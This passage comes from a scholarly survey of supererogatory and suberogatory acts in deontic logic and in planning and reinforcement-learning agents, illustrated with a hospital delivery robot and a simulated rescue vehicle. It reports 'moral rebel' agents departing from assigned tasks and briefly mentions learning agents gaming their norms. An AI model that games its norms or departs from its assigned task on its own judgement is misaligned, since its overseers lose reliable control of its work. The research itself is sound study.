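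Permitting a rude act but counting the rudeness against it avoids inventing a rule. Suppose the robot treats rudeness as equivalent to two minutes of delay. It will push ahead to save three minutes but not to save one, which may be roughly what the hospital wants. However, giving up the charging slot also counts against an act. If the robot treats that as two minutes of delay too, it stores the rude delivery and the helpful one in the same way, as permitted acts each equivalent to two minutes of delay. Its record doesn't show that the rudeness is a reason to think less of the first act, while giving up the slot is part of what makes the second generous.

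Even tracking moral costs separately would not determine which cost counts as neutral. Suppose the helpful, normal and rude deliveries cost −1, 0 and 1. Adding 1 to each gives 0, 1 and 2. The robot makes the same choices, but a normal delivery now has a positive cost, as if waiting its turn were a minor offence. Costs are enough to determine the robot's choices, but they don't show whether an option is bad or just less good than another.

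If suberogation has its own status, pushing ahead can be both permitted and bad. The robot can tell the nurse that it broke no rule but was inconsiderate, and it can apologise for treating a patient badly without confessing to a violation. It can also recognise that a visitor is being rude without trying to stop him. Under Liberto's theory, the robot would also not intervene, since others have a reason not to interfere with mere wrongs, but it should say that the visitor did something impermissible.

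The label "suberogatory" gives no guidance on when to push ahead. A robot that never does a suberogatory act treats the label as a prohibition, while the label has no effect on a robot that ignores it. The designer still needs a rule for weighing rudeness against delay, and probably a measure of how bad each act is, since edging in front of a healthy nurse is not as bad as shoving a patient aside.

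The designer also cannot safely attach the label to "pushing ahead" once and for all. Harman suggests that an otherwise bad act may not be bad when refraining from it would require a large enough sacrifice. Breaking a promise is usually bad, for example, but may not be if keeping it has become unexpectedly burdensome. Similarly, pushing ahead might not be bad if a patient urgently needs the medicine. The appraisal also depends on what the person knows, since a porter who does not see the queue is careless at worst. It would be safer for the robot to work out the status each time from McNamara's four conditions, using what it knows about the options and the person's reasons. It could do this fairly easily for its own options, but it will often have to guess why a visitor pushed ahead.

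## Reasons that justify an act without requiring it

A designer who uses DWE, or the scale for praise and blame, has to decide beforehand which options are acceptable. Neither system explains why a better option is not required. Philosophers call this the classic paradox of supererogation. If the moral reasons favour one act over all the others, it is hard to see what could entitle anyone to do something else. Muñoz (2021), in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that an option is obligatory whenever there is more reason to choose it than any alternative.

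### Making the best a duty

Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Fritts and Miller's *Must We Be Perfect?* defends what it calls perfectionism, the view that the best possible act is always obligatory. If several acts tie for best, the duty is to do one of them. On this view, if going into the burning building was the best thing McNamara's mailwoman could do, she had to do it. An act can still be good without being obligatory, but only if it falls short of duty. For example, giving to a decent charity may be good even when giving to a much more effective one is required.

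Fritts and Miller argue mainly that perfectionism is simpler. It needs only moral reasons and one sense of "ought", which gets stronger as the reasons do, and it puts obligation at the top of the scale. Anyone who believes in supererogation has to draw the line for obligation lower and explain why it belongs there. Fritts and Miller find no natural place for that line in Kantian ethics, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. They also cite evidence that people overestimate their own goodness, which weakens the common feeling that we already do most of what we have to.

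The appeal to a single "ought" is doubtful. Knoks and Streit (2023) report in *Beyond reasons and obligations* an emerging consensus among linguists in favour of a distinction like McNamara's between "must" and the weaker "ought". A theory with a single "ought" is simpler, but it leaves out a distinction that speakers make.

Perfectionists also have trouble explaining why few people would blame a passer-by for not risking her life for a stranger. Fritts and Miller reply that she may have failed in a duty but have an excuse, such as ignorance, inability or the act's extreme demands. Ignorance is a convincing excuse, because someone who doesn't know about a fire isn't choosing to ignore it. But a passer-by who knows what a rescue would involve, and declines because it would probably kill her, is giving a reason for her choice, which looks more like a justification than an excuse.

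### Two roles for reasons

The philosophers Joshua Gert and Patricia Greenspan consider the burden on the agent a real justification. In Gert's terms, a reason can have requiring strength, which exposes people to criticism if they don't comply, and justifying strength, which answers such criticism. Some reasons are purely justifying, so they can make an act permissible but never required. Greenspan similarly distinguishes reasons that count against an act from reasons that only make an act eligible for choice. Reasons of the first kind require some alternative to the act unless other reasons counterbalance them.

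For the mailwoman, the toddler's danger is a requiring reason to go in, and the danger to her is a purely justifying reason to stay out. The second reason makes staying out permissible but can't make it a duty, so she may also go in. Going in is still the best option because it complies with the requiring reason.

One could instead suppose that the reasons for helping others merely recommend and never require. Muñoz lists Horgan and Timmons among those who have proposed something like this, and repeats the standard objection, that it would permit us to let people die when saving them costs almost nothing. The dual-role answer avoids this because the purely justifying reason comes from the sacrifice. If saving someone costs nothing, there is no such reason, and the rescue is a duty. (Whether a robot has any interests that could supply one is a separate question.)

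### Building a logic from reasons

Knoks and Streit turn this idea into a defeasible logic, which is a logic whose conclusions can change when new facts or stronger reasons come in. They describe a situation by its "context", which has four parts:

- W, the background facts.
- R, the requiring reasons.
- J, the justifying reasons. This includes everything in R, since a reason that can require an act can also justify it. The reasons in J but not in R are purely justifying.
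- <, the priorities, which specify that some reasons outweigh others. Many pairs of reasons may have no priority between them.

They write !A for "there is a reason for A". In their main example, Save One or Two, Alice and Bob are inside a collapsing building. You could save either of them without sacrificing anything, but if you saved both, you would lose your legs. A stands for saving Alice, B for saving Bob, and L for losing your legs. The only background fact is (A & B) → L. The requiring reasons are !A and !B, the one purely justifying reason is !¬L, and there are no priorities.

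These reasons conflict, since you can't save both people and keep your legs. To find the sets of reasons that you could act on together, Knoks and Streit adapt a method from the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka:

1. List the reasons from strongest to weakest, in any order that respects the priorities.
2. Start with an empty set and add the strongest reason.
3. Keep adding the strongest remaining reason that is consistent with the background facts and with the reasons already in the set.
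4. Stop when no other reason fits.
5. Repeat for every other order that respects the priorities.

Brewka's method discards a reason only if it conflicts with stronger reasons that the method has kept. Suppose the strongest of three reasons conflicts only with the second, and the second also conflicts with the third. The method discards the second, so nothing it has kept conflicts with the third, and the third stays. A simpler method, which discards any reason that conflicts with a stronger one, would needlessly discard the third too.

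Save One or Two has six possible orders, but only the top two reasons matter, because the third never fits.

| Strongest two reasons | Resulting set | What you do |
|---|---|---|
| !A and !B | {A, B} | save both and lose your legs |
| !A and !¬L | {A, ¬L} | save only Alice |
| !B and !¬L | {B, ¬L} | save only Bob |

Knoks and Streit then define three operators:

- Ought(X) holds if X follows from every set built from the requiring reasons alone.
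- Must(X) holds if X follows from every set built from the requiring reasons together with any selection of the purely justifying ones, from none of them to all of them.
- Can(X) holds if X follows from at least one of those sets.

In each case, the background facts may help to derive X.

The requiring reasons alone produce only the set {A, B}, so you ought to save both people. With the purely justifying reason included, all three sets in the table are possible. You save someone in each of them, so you must save Alice or Bob. You don't have to save both, because in two of the sets you save only one person. Saving both is permitted, and so is keeping your legs.

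This answers the classic paradox without storing a verdict on any act. Saving both is best because it complies with every requiring reason, and it is optional because the reason to keep your legs justifies not complying with one of those reasons. As in DWE, you ought to do whatever you must do, and you can do whatever you ought to do.

"Can" is narrower here than permission in SDL, where anything that isn't forbidden is permitted. If no reason bears on whether a robot's light blinks, neither blinking nor not blinking follows from any set, so the robot can't derive that the light may blink or that it must not. A designer would probably want a second, weaker kind of permission for such cases, under which an act is permitted if the robot isn't required to refrain from it.

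### All or nothing

A small change to the example raises a serious problem for rankings. In a case that Joe Horton published in 2017, the rescuer makes the same sacrifice whether she saves one person or two. In Knoks and Streit's version, you will lose your legs whether you save Alice, Bob or both. Walking away seems permissible, because the sacrifice is so large. Saving both seems permissible and admirable. But saving only one seems wrong, because you would be letting the other die when you could save them with no further sacrifice.

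Saving one person also seems better than saving no one, and no ranking with a threshold for acceptability can fit all these judgements. If walking away is acceptable and saving one person is better, then saving one person must be acceptable too, wherever the threshold is set. Knoks and Streit note that Åqvist's system has the same problem, even though it allows any number of levels of goodness.

In their own logic, only the background facts change, to A → L and B → L, meaning that saving either Alice or Bob entails losing your legs. If the reason to keep your legs comes first, it rules out both rescues, and you save no one. If the reason to save Alice comes first, you lose your legs, which rules out the reason to keep them. The reason to save Bob then conflicts with nothing, so you save both. The same happens if the reason to save Bob comes first. The only possible sets are therefore {A,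 B} and {¬L}, so you may save both or neither, but you must not save only one.

Muñoz gets the same result with numbers. Muñoz replaces purely justifying reasons with "prerogatives", which make an act permissible without counting in its favour, and gives the options these illustrative weights:

| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Save no one | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

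An option is permissible if its reasons and prerogatives together weigh at least as much as the reasons for each alternative. The reasons for saving both weigh 10, so saving no one, with a total of 11, is permissible, and saving one, with a total of 5, is not. Although saving no one has the highest total, saving both isn't wrong, because a prerogative can help justify an option but can't count against the alternatives.

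### The principle that has to go

Horton presented the case as a puzzle:

1. It is permissible to save neither person.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither person rather than save only one.
5. But 4 is clearly false.

Knoks and Streit reject the third claim. They read "rather than" as a conditional, so claim 4 becomes "if you aren't going to save both, you must save neither". To test this, they add "you won't save both" to the background facts. The possible sets are then {A}, {B} and {¬L}. You may save one person or no one, but you ought to save one, because the requiring reasons alone leave only {A} and {B}. The logic therefore yields sensible advice for someone who has already ruled out the best option.

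They also prove two weaker principles, which they think explain why the third claim seems true. If X is permissible and Y is wrong, X is still permissible when you have to choose between the two. If you ought to do X and Y is wrong, you still ought to do X in that choice. As they concede, however, both follow from more general principles that hold whether or not Y is wrong. This makes it less clear that the two principles explain the appeal of a claim about wrong acts.

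Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) contains better evidence against the third claim. One button saves a hundred children. A second button saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either one drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. Doing nothing seems permissible, and pressing the first button seems wrong, since the second does more good at the same cost. By Horton's principle, anyone who isn't going to press the second button ought to let the hundred children die, which is absurd.

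Pummer shows that the principle works well in other cases. For example, if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing rather than something nasty. The difference is probably that there is a requiring reason to save one person rather than no one, but none to make a nasty remark rather than stay silent.

Horton keeps the principle and rejects the first claim for some people. On this solution, anyone willing to give up her arms to save one person ought to save both, while someone unwilling may walk away. Pummer points out that self-sacrifice could then never be supererogatory, because being willing to make the sacrifice would make it a duty. Also, if two people both walked away, one willing to help but too attached to her arms and the other entirely unwilling, only the willing one would have done wrong.

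Tucker defends the link between permission and goodness differently in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*. He holds that permissible acts are always better than wrong alternatives, because otherwise morality would include the instruction "Don't do what it is better to do". Saving one of two people is therefore better than saving no one when those are the only options, but worse when it is also possible to save both.

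If Tucker is right, a ranking with a threshold is still tenable. It would place saving both first, saving no one second and saving one last, with the threshold just above the last. But this ranks leaving two people to die above leaving one to die, and a logic that bases conditional advice on the ranking would imply that someone who won't save both should save nobody. Tucker agrees that such a person ought to save one, but only on a particular reading of that advice. Knoks and Streit's logic produces the advice to save one directly, which seems a good reason to prefer their logic.

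### Could DWE drop the threshold?

McNamara could avoid the problem without reversing the ranking. The basic version of DWE ranks only the acceptable worlds, so a designer could classify saving both and saving neither as acceptable and exclude saving one. But the system could not then represent that saving one is better than saving neither.

McNamara's extended ranking can express this because it includes unacceptable worlds. Without the optional condition that any world at least as good as an acceptable one is also acceptable, saving one person can rank above walking away and still be forbidden.

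Knoks and Streit accept that McNamara could drop the guarantee, but object that someone would then have to specify by hand in the model which acts are permitted. McNamara's 2022 conditional version of DWE would also need changes, because its proof of Horton's principle depends on the guarantee.

Knoks and Streit's logic also needs someone to decide by hand which reasons require an act, which only justify it, and which outweigh others. But those decisions carry over from one situation to the next. The same three reasons gave the right permissions in both Save One or Two and All or Nothing, whereas a designer using DWE without the guarantee would have to enter a new list of acceptable worlds. However, DWE can express "the least you can do", which Knoks and Streit concede their own system can't easily do.

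### Three other systems

Mullins (2021) also developed a logic with requiring and justifying reasons. Like Knoks and Streit's system, it builds on Horty's work, but it first derives what is required, almost entirely from the requiring reasons. According to Knoks and Streit, this gives the wrong answers in Save One or Two. If the dangers to Alice and Bob are requiring reasons, you must save both and lose your legs. If they are only justifying reasons, you may walk away from people you could easily have saved. A designer could enter a single requiring reason to save Alice or Bob, but that would just write the desired answer into the description.

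In *Beyond the Call of Duty* (2015), Ulla Wessels uses a case about donations to reject thresholds. A donor has to give at least €50, which saves one life. Giving €5,000 saves 100 lives, €10,000 saves 101 and €10,050 saves 200. Wessels argues that giving exactly €10,000 is wrong, even though it does far more good than the required €50, because another €50 would save 99 more people. She calls this a "supererogation hole", a wrong option with supererogatory ones on either side.

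To detect such holes, Wessels compares options in pairs. One option is supererogatory relative to another if it is at least as good morally, costs the agent more, and the cost is large enough compared with the moral gain. An act is then supererogatory overall if it passes three tests:

- It is supererogatory relative to some other option.
- Every better option is supererogatory relative to the act itself.
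- Every better option is supererogatory relative to that other option.

In All or Nothing, saving one person fails the second test, because saving both costs no more.

A harder case for Wessels arises when every further €50 saves another 100 lives. If a donor who gives €10,000 has to add €50, the same argument seems to apply at €10,050 and at every step after that, until she has a duty to give €50,000. Wessels suggests a "bulk discount", by which people are required to add less as their sacrifices grow. At €11,000, for example, the donor might have to add only €25. But Wessels admits that the total required could still grow past any limit, only more slowly. The problem arises for anyone who thinks that people must make the best use of a sacrifice even when the sacrifice itself isn't required. In *Supererogation and Optimisation*, Barry and Lazar (2024) call this view Symmetry and compare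 it with two alternatives.

Sven Ove Hansson proposed a simpler account in 2015, on which an act is supererogatory relative to an obligatory act if it is a better variant of that act. One act is a variant of another if doing the first logically entails doing the second. This account fits the robot that carries a nurse's load while making a required delivery. But Knoks and Streit object that no act seems obligatory in All or Nothing, so saving both isn't a variant of any duty. Hansson could reply that "save both or save neither" is obligatory, as it is in Knoks and Streit's own logic, and that saving both is the better way to comply. But "save both or save neither" is hardly an act in the ordinary sense, and Knoks and Streit also worry that what counts as a variant will be arbitrary.

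### How much a reason weighs

Knoks and Streit's priorities specify which of two reasons is stronger, but not by how much. Suppose you could save Alice and Bob with no harm to yourself beyond a broken fingernail. With no priorities, their logic still permits you to save neither, because a purely justifying reason of any strength is enough. A designer has to specify that each life outweighs the fingernail to make saving both a duty.

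The logic has trouble with large numbers of people because the reasons to save them don't add up. If no single life outranks your legs, you are permitted to keep your legs however many people are in the building. The designer would need to add a further reason to save the whole group and give it a higher priority. Numerical weights handle this more naturally. In Tucker's illustration, each life has a requiring weight of 100 and avoiding severe burns has a justifying weight of 500, so staying outside is permissible when five people need rescuing but not when six do.

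But single numbers fail in a case from Frances Kamm. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you could save a stranger's life, but you would be terribly injured. You may do nothing rather than save the stranger, and you may save the stranger rather than keep your promise, but you may not do nothing rather than keep your promise. If doing nothing had one large prerogative, as in the table above, that prerogative would be enough to justify breaking the promise. Muñoz concludes that prerogatives have to be comparative, because doing nothing spares you an injury only when the alternative is the rescue, not when it is lunch.

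Knoks and Streit leave this puzzle for later work, but their definitions give the intuitive answers. The reason to avoid injury conflicts only with the rescue, so whenever it comes first, the reason to keep the promise is compatible with it. The two possible sets are therefore saving the stranger, or avoiding injury and going to lunch. You must do one or the other. If lunch is no longer possible, you may do nothing.

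### Why the rude delivery still has no mark of its own

At the hospital lift, the robot might have requiring reasons to deliver the medicine by ten, to carry the nurse's load and to wait its turn. It might also have purely justifying reasons to keep its charging slot and to save time. Carrying the load costs it the slot, saving time means pushing ahead, and it can't push ahead while carrying the load. With no priorities, Knoks and Streit's method produces three sets:

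- Deliver, wait and carry the load (the helpful delivery, H).
- Deliver, wait and keep the slot (the normal delivery, N).
- Deliver, save time and keep the slot (the rude delivery, R).

The robot must deliver, ought to deliver helpfully, and may deliver in any of the three ways. These are the right deontic statuses, and the designer didn't have to enter any of them directly. The result depends on treating saved time as a justification, because pushing ahead would otherwise be forbidden.

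However, leaving the load and pushing ahead now have the same status. Each is permissible, although the robot ought to do otherwise. The logic can't separate them because the two choices have the same structure. When deciding whether to help, the robot has a requiring reason to carry the load and a purely justifying reason to keep its slot. When deciding whether to push ahead, it has a requiring reason to wait its turn and a purely justifying reason to save time. In each case, it can't do both things. Replacing "carry the load" with "wait" and "keep the slot" with "save time" turns the first description into the second, so every conclusion about declining to help has an exact counterpart about pushing ahead.

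An act can be permissible, although the agent ought to do something else, without being suberogatory. In Save One or Two, saving only Alice is permissible and you ought to save both, but you do nothing bad if you save only her and keep your legs. A designer who defined suberogatory acts by those two conditions would capture only acts that fall short of the best, as "permissibly suboptimal" does in DWE.

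Gert's description of the two roles suggests why the mark is missing. Justifying strength is supposed to answer criticism, and in Save One or Two it answers all of it, because nobody could fairly complain that you kept your legs. At the lift, the time saved makes pushing ahead permissible, but the patient can still think badly of it. A logic of reasons would need to distinguish justifications that remove all criticism from those that only stop the act from being wrong.

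Tucker's account contains something close to this. In it, reasons can have "commending" weight as well as requiring and justifying weight. Commending weight makes an act better than some alternative with the same deontic status. Tucker adds in a footnote that reasons might also have "discommending" weight, which would make an act worse than such an alternative, but largely sets the idea aside. A designer could use both, so that the nurse's relief commends carrying the load, the patient's treatment discommends pushing ahead, and neither weight applies to a normal delivery. But the designer would have to decide case by case which weight to use. In Save One or Two, saving both people is better than saving one, but the requiring and justifying reasons don't determine whether this is because saving both is commended or because saving one is discommended.

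## What planning and learning agents can represent

The logics described so far classify options that someone has already listed. A working robot also has to choose among them, usually by planning ahead or by following a policy learned from rewards. To handle supererogatory and suberogatory acts properly, it would have to store their status, take that status into account when it acts, and report it to people who ask, but current designs rarely do all three.

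### A rescue robot that makes detours

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle that can save more people than its user asks it to. The user assigns it one victim to take to a safe haven, but it can carry two people at once and may find other victims on the way. Each victim has a deadline, after which nobody can rescue them. The vehicle also has a norm to avoid hazard zones.

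Five agents use the same planner and start with the same plan for the assigned rescue. They differ only in how they may change the plan along the way. The last column gives the share of runs in which each agent completed the assigned rescue when hazard zones didn't slow it down.

| Agent | Makes extra rescues | Avoids hazard zones | Assigned rescue completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | 1.000 |
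| Utilitarian | yes | no | 0.633 |
| Deontic | no | yes | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | only if it can still complete the assigned rescue | yes | 0.811 |

The dutiful agent makes a detour for an extra victim only if three conditions hold:

- The detour is allowed, which here means that the extra victim isn't in a hazard zone.
- The agent can still reach the assigned victim before the deadline.
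- The detour increases utility. The agent gets 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and loses 100 for each death, with smaller deductions for time and exposure to hazards.

It may also make only one extra rescue per mission. The utilitarian-deontic agent has neither this limit nor the second condition.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five agents on the same 1,000 random maps, each with five victims and five hazard zones. The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.540 people per run, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither ever entered a hazard zone. Without the assigned rescues, the averages are about 0.73 and 0.85, respectively. The utilitarian-deontic agent made more extra rescues but often lost the person it had been sent to save, probably because its rule evaluates a detour only up to the moment when the agent picks up the extra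 victim. A five-move detour loses 5 points and gains 50, so the agent usually makes it, even if it will then reach the assigned victim too late.

The dutiful agent did about as well (0.812) when each move into a hazard zone took six units of time instead of one. The amoral agent fell to 0.726, because it lost time driving through the zones.

The extra rescues do a lot of good and the user didn't ask for them, but calling them supererogatory is an interpretation. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call them "opportunistic" and treat them as a form of moral rebellion, meaning a departure from the assigned task on moral grounds. An act outside someone's orders can still be a moral duty. Most people would say that a driver with a spare seat has to pick up a dying person if it takes only a few extra moves.

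The agent treats none of these rescues as optional. It makes the detour whenever the conditions hold and never otherwise. It doesn't store the fact that declining would break no rule, though it could. It does record that it has made an extra rescue, and could in principle report this, but it uses the record only to enforce the limit of one. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe this limit as an implementation policy, not as a view about how much morality can demand.

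The dutiful agent also can't do what McNamara's mailwoman did, because here going into a dangerous place to save someone violates a norm. The hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the map, and the dutiful agent failed to complete the assigned rescue in about a fifth of runs, probably mostly because the victim was inside a zone. When the paper says that crossing a zone is "permitted but constitutes a norm violation", "permitted" means only that the simulation lets the vehicle drive there, so the phrase doesn't describe a suberogatory act, though it sounds as if it does. The agents that follow the norm treat crossing a zone as something to avoid whenever they have an alternative.

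Under the dutiful agent's rule, the robot at the hospital lift would carry the nurse's load if doing so was allowed, left enough time to deliver the medicine by ten, and increased utility. It would push ahead of the patient under the same conditions, so the rule doesn't represent the first act as generous or the second as rude.

### One number for duty and merit

Many robots learn what to do instead of planning it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually finds a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that maximises its total reward. Everything the designer wants from the agent has to affect that total.

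Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for delivering by ten and 3 for carrying the nurse's load. Pushing ahead gains 1 point for the time saved and loses 2 for making people wait. Helping also makes the robot lose its charging slot, which is worth 2 points when its battery is nearly full and 4 when it is low.

| Delivery | Battery nearly full | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (H) | 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 | 10 + 3 − 4 = 9 |
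| Normal (N) | 10 | 10 |
| Rude (R) | 10 + 1 − 2 = 9 | 10 + 1 − 2 = 9 |
| Fails to deliver (F) | 0 | 0 |

With a full battery the robot always carries the load, and with a low battery it never does, so it does the supererogatory act exactly when doing so scores higher. The robot is free to choose only if the slot is worth exactly 3 points, because helping and not helping then score the same. But then the reward no longer represents helping as better.

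The robot treats its duty the same way. If a doctor offers it an errand worth 12 points that would make the medicine late, it runs the errand. The designer could prevent this by raising the reward for delivery to 1,000, but that wouldn't help with the other two acts. If a backlog of orders makes the saved time worth 3 points, pushing ahead scores 1 point more than waiting, and a robot with a low battery will push ahead.

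The totals also don't show whether carrying the load was a favour or a duty. In a second hospital where robots have to carry loads, the designer might replace the 3-point bonus for helping with a 3-point penalty for leaving a load on the floor. Every total in the table would fall by 3, so the robot would make the same choices in both hospitals. If the nurse asked whether it had to help, the robot couldn't answer from the totals.

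Over a whole shift, the two hospitals' robots might behave differently, in ways that neither designer wants. A robot that earns a bonus for each load has an incentive to look for nurses who are carrying things, perhaps neglecting its deliveries. A robot that loses points for each load it leaves has an incentive to take routes that avoid nurses. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* discusses a related problem, "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent finds ways to game its norms.

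Some systems do combine everything in one number. The same thesis describes AJAR, in which one component judges how well an act serves a moral value. AJAR converts this judgement to a number and combines it with the reward for the agent's main task. The learning agent receives only the combined number, without any good grounds the component may have had for its judgement.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* applies moral terms to rewards more carefully. It proposes that, given a moral reward function, an act is good if its reward is positive, bad if its reward is negative, and right if it belongs to the optimal policy. An act can therefore be good without being right. For the robot with the full battery, a normal delivery would be good, but not what it ought to do.

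But the good acts that this scheme leaves optional are not supererogatory, because they fall short of the best, whereas a supererogatory act is better than what duty requires. The paper also sets praise and blame aside as less relevant to machine ethics. This may be reasonable for deciding what a robot should do, but it rules out any description of supererogatory or suberogatory acts that depends on praise or blame.

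### Obligation as whatever the best action brings about

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) derive a learning agent's obligations directly from its rewards, using a logic called expected act utilitarianism. The value of an action is the average value of the situations it might lead to, assuming the agent makes the best choice in each. An action is optimal if no other available action has a higher value. The agent ought to bring about A if every optimal action guarantees A.

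In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's small example, one action has a value of 7.5. The other leads to a second choice, between options worth 7.0 and 6.8, so its value is 7.0. The first action is therefore the only optimal one, and the agent ought to bring about whatever that action guarantees. If the option worth 7.0 were worth 10, the agent should take the second action and then choose that option. But the second action doesn't guarantee the good result, because the agent might then choose the option worth 6.8. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add "strategic" obligations, which cover whatever every optimal policy guarantees.

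Under this definition, the table of rewards makes carrying the load obligatory when the battery is nearly full, because the helpful delivery is the only optimal one. When the battery is low, carrying the load is forbidden, because normal delivery is the only optimal action. Helping is optional only if the slot is worth exactly 3 points. This definition follows the best-worlds reading of SDL, with rewards supplying the ranking.

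The logic is more useful when the designer states an obligation separately instead of deriving it from the rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 anywhere else, so the shortest route is best. But the drone should also stay away from a children's playground, and in windy conditions its moves succeed only 70% of the time. The designer can therefore require it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least, say, 0.75, and then look for the highest-reward policy that meets this requirement.

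A threshold like this represents a minimum and leaves room for doing more. A drone that avoids the playground with a probability of 0.95 is safer than it has to be. But the requirement treats 0.95 and 0.75 as equally acceptable, so it gives the drone no moral reason to exceed the minimum. A drone that maximises its reward has no reason to exceed 0.75 if the extra safety would reduce that reward.

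Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also keep the agent's task apart from its norms. In one example, a home care robot earns rewards for finishing its tasks quickly. The norms might require medication to follow breakfast on most days, but permit the robot to let someone linger over her coffee. Their algorithm changes the robot's policy step by step to earn more reward, and accepts only changes that keep it within the norms. The algorithm may stop before finding the best such policy. In one test, with its best setting, it found that policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

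If the only norm at the lift is to deliver by ten, this design assigns the right deontic statuses, and the task reward determines which permitted delivery the robot makes. Makarova and Abbas suggest that such a norm corresponds to a second, hidden reward, and that complying with the norm means maximising that reward. For all three deliveries to be permitted, the hidden reward must be the same for each. If it were even slightly higher for the helpful delivery, helping would become a duty. So the reward that determines the robot's obligations can't also record which permitted acts are better.

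The hidden reward might also not exist in a usable form. Researchers have shown that rewards added up step by step can't capture some common goals, and Makarova and Abbas suspect they can't capture some of their norms. If so, a designer would need a logical rule to decide which courses of events are best, even though the rewards were meant to decide that.

### Learning which reasons create duties

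An agent could instead learn which facts matter morally. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a prototype for a simulated robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, or the robot may knock them in, and they will drown unless it rescues them.

The robot uses rules that turn facts into obligations. If someone is in the water, it has an obligation to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it has an obligation not to push them off. It can also store which of two obligations takes priority when it can't meet both. A "moral judge", which could be a group of the system's stakeholders, corrects the robot's mistakes. For example, if the robot drives past a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the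 missing rule.

This robot can explain its actions much better than one that has only a total reward. For example, it can say that it stopped because someone was drowning. But because its rules turn reasons into obligations, every reason it learns is a requiring reason. If the judge tells it that the nurse's heavy load is a reason to help, it learns a duty to carry loads. Otherwise, it doesn't count the load as a reason at all. The judge can't tell the robot that helping was kind but not required.

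Dargasz's rules and Knoks and Streit's logic are both based on John Horty's work, so adding purely justifying reasons to the rules seems feasible. The robot could then learn that keeping its charging slot justifies leaving the load. But leaving the load and pushing ahead would still have the same status, as they do in Knoks and Streit's logic. For the robot to distinguish them, the judge would also have to tell it whether a permitted act deserves criticism.

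### Separate rewards for violations and praise

Another option is to give the agent several rewards and keep them separate. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review of the field, many designs add a reward for ethical behaviour to the reward for the task. Others may penalise unethical behaviour but do not reward ethical behaviour.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) presents a design of the second kind. The agent has one reward function for its task and another that punishes it for violating its norms. At the lift, the second function would punish only a failed delivery, so the robot would choose among the other three by task reward alone.

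Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, come closest to representing supererogation. They punish violations and separately reward praiseworthy acts. Suppose carrying the load earns 1 point for praise and no punishment, while a normal delivery earns neither. If the robot also stores that leaving the load incurs no punishment, it has the information to report that helping was good but not required.

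The difficulty is that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an aligned agent as one that always respects the norms *and* acts in the most praiseworthy way possible. They combine the separate rewards, weighting them so that the agent learns to behave this way. A robot trained like this would carry the load every time, however much battery this used. It would count as misaligned if it waited politely, delivered the medicine on time and left the load, even though it had done everything the hospital requires.

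The design also needs a way to handle suberogatory acts, which are bad but permitted. If the agent is punished only for violations and rewarded only for praiseworthy acts, pushing ahead scores 0 on both, just like waiting. When nobody has a load to carry, the robot will therefore push ahead to save time. The designer could add a penalty for suberogatory acts, but a robot that had to minimise this penalty before considering its task would treat those acts as prohibited.

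*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to this design that handles several moral values at once. The values have a fixed order, and the agent considers a lower one only to choose between options that do equally well on the higher ones. One value, "achievement", represents the agent's own objective and can't come first.

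A fixed order like this leaves little room for optional sacrifices. If helpfulness ranks above achievement, the robot gives up its charging slot to do even the smallest favour. If the order is reversed, it helps only when helping doesn't interfere with its own objective.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* objects to treating achievement as a moral value. If achievement ranks above any moral value, the agent will sometimes put its own interests before morality, and the paper counts this as training it to behave immorally. But this criticism assumes that doing less than the morally best thing is always immoral, which defenders of supererogation deny. If a robot's objective can justify doing less good, as a person's own interests can, ranking achievement above helpfulness could be a crude way of representing that permission.

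Some researchers avoid choosing an order. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the argument that separate rewards may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single number. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the rewards separate and considers the whole Pareto set, which contains every policy that can't be improved on one reward without doing worse on another. Suppose one reward measures how the robot's delivery affects other people, and another measures how much time and battery it saves. The Pareto set then includes the helpful delivery, which is best for other people, the rude one, which saves the most time and battery, and the normal one, which is in between on both.

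So the Pareto set contains exactly the three permitted deliveries, but only by luck. If staying at the charging station saves even more battery, failing to deliver will be in the set too. The duty to deliver would have to be a separate constraint, as in Makarova and Abbas's design. The designer would also need a rule for choosing from the set, perhaps one that lets the robot give up one charging slot per shift for favours. The dutiful rescue agent's limit of one extra rescue is similar, though it doesn't take into account how much the next person needs help.

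### When a new option changes an act's status

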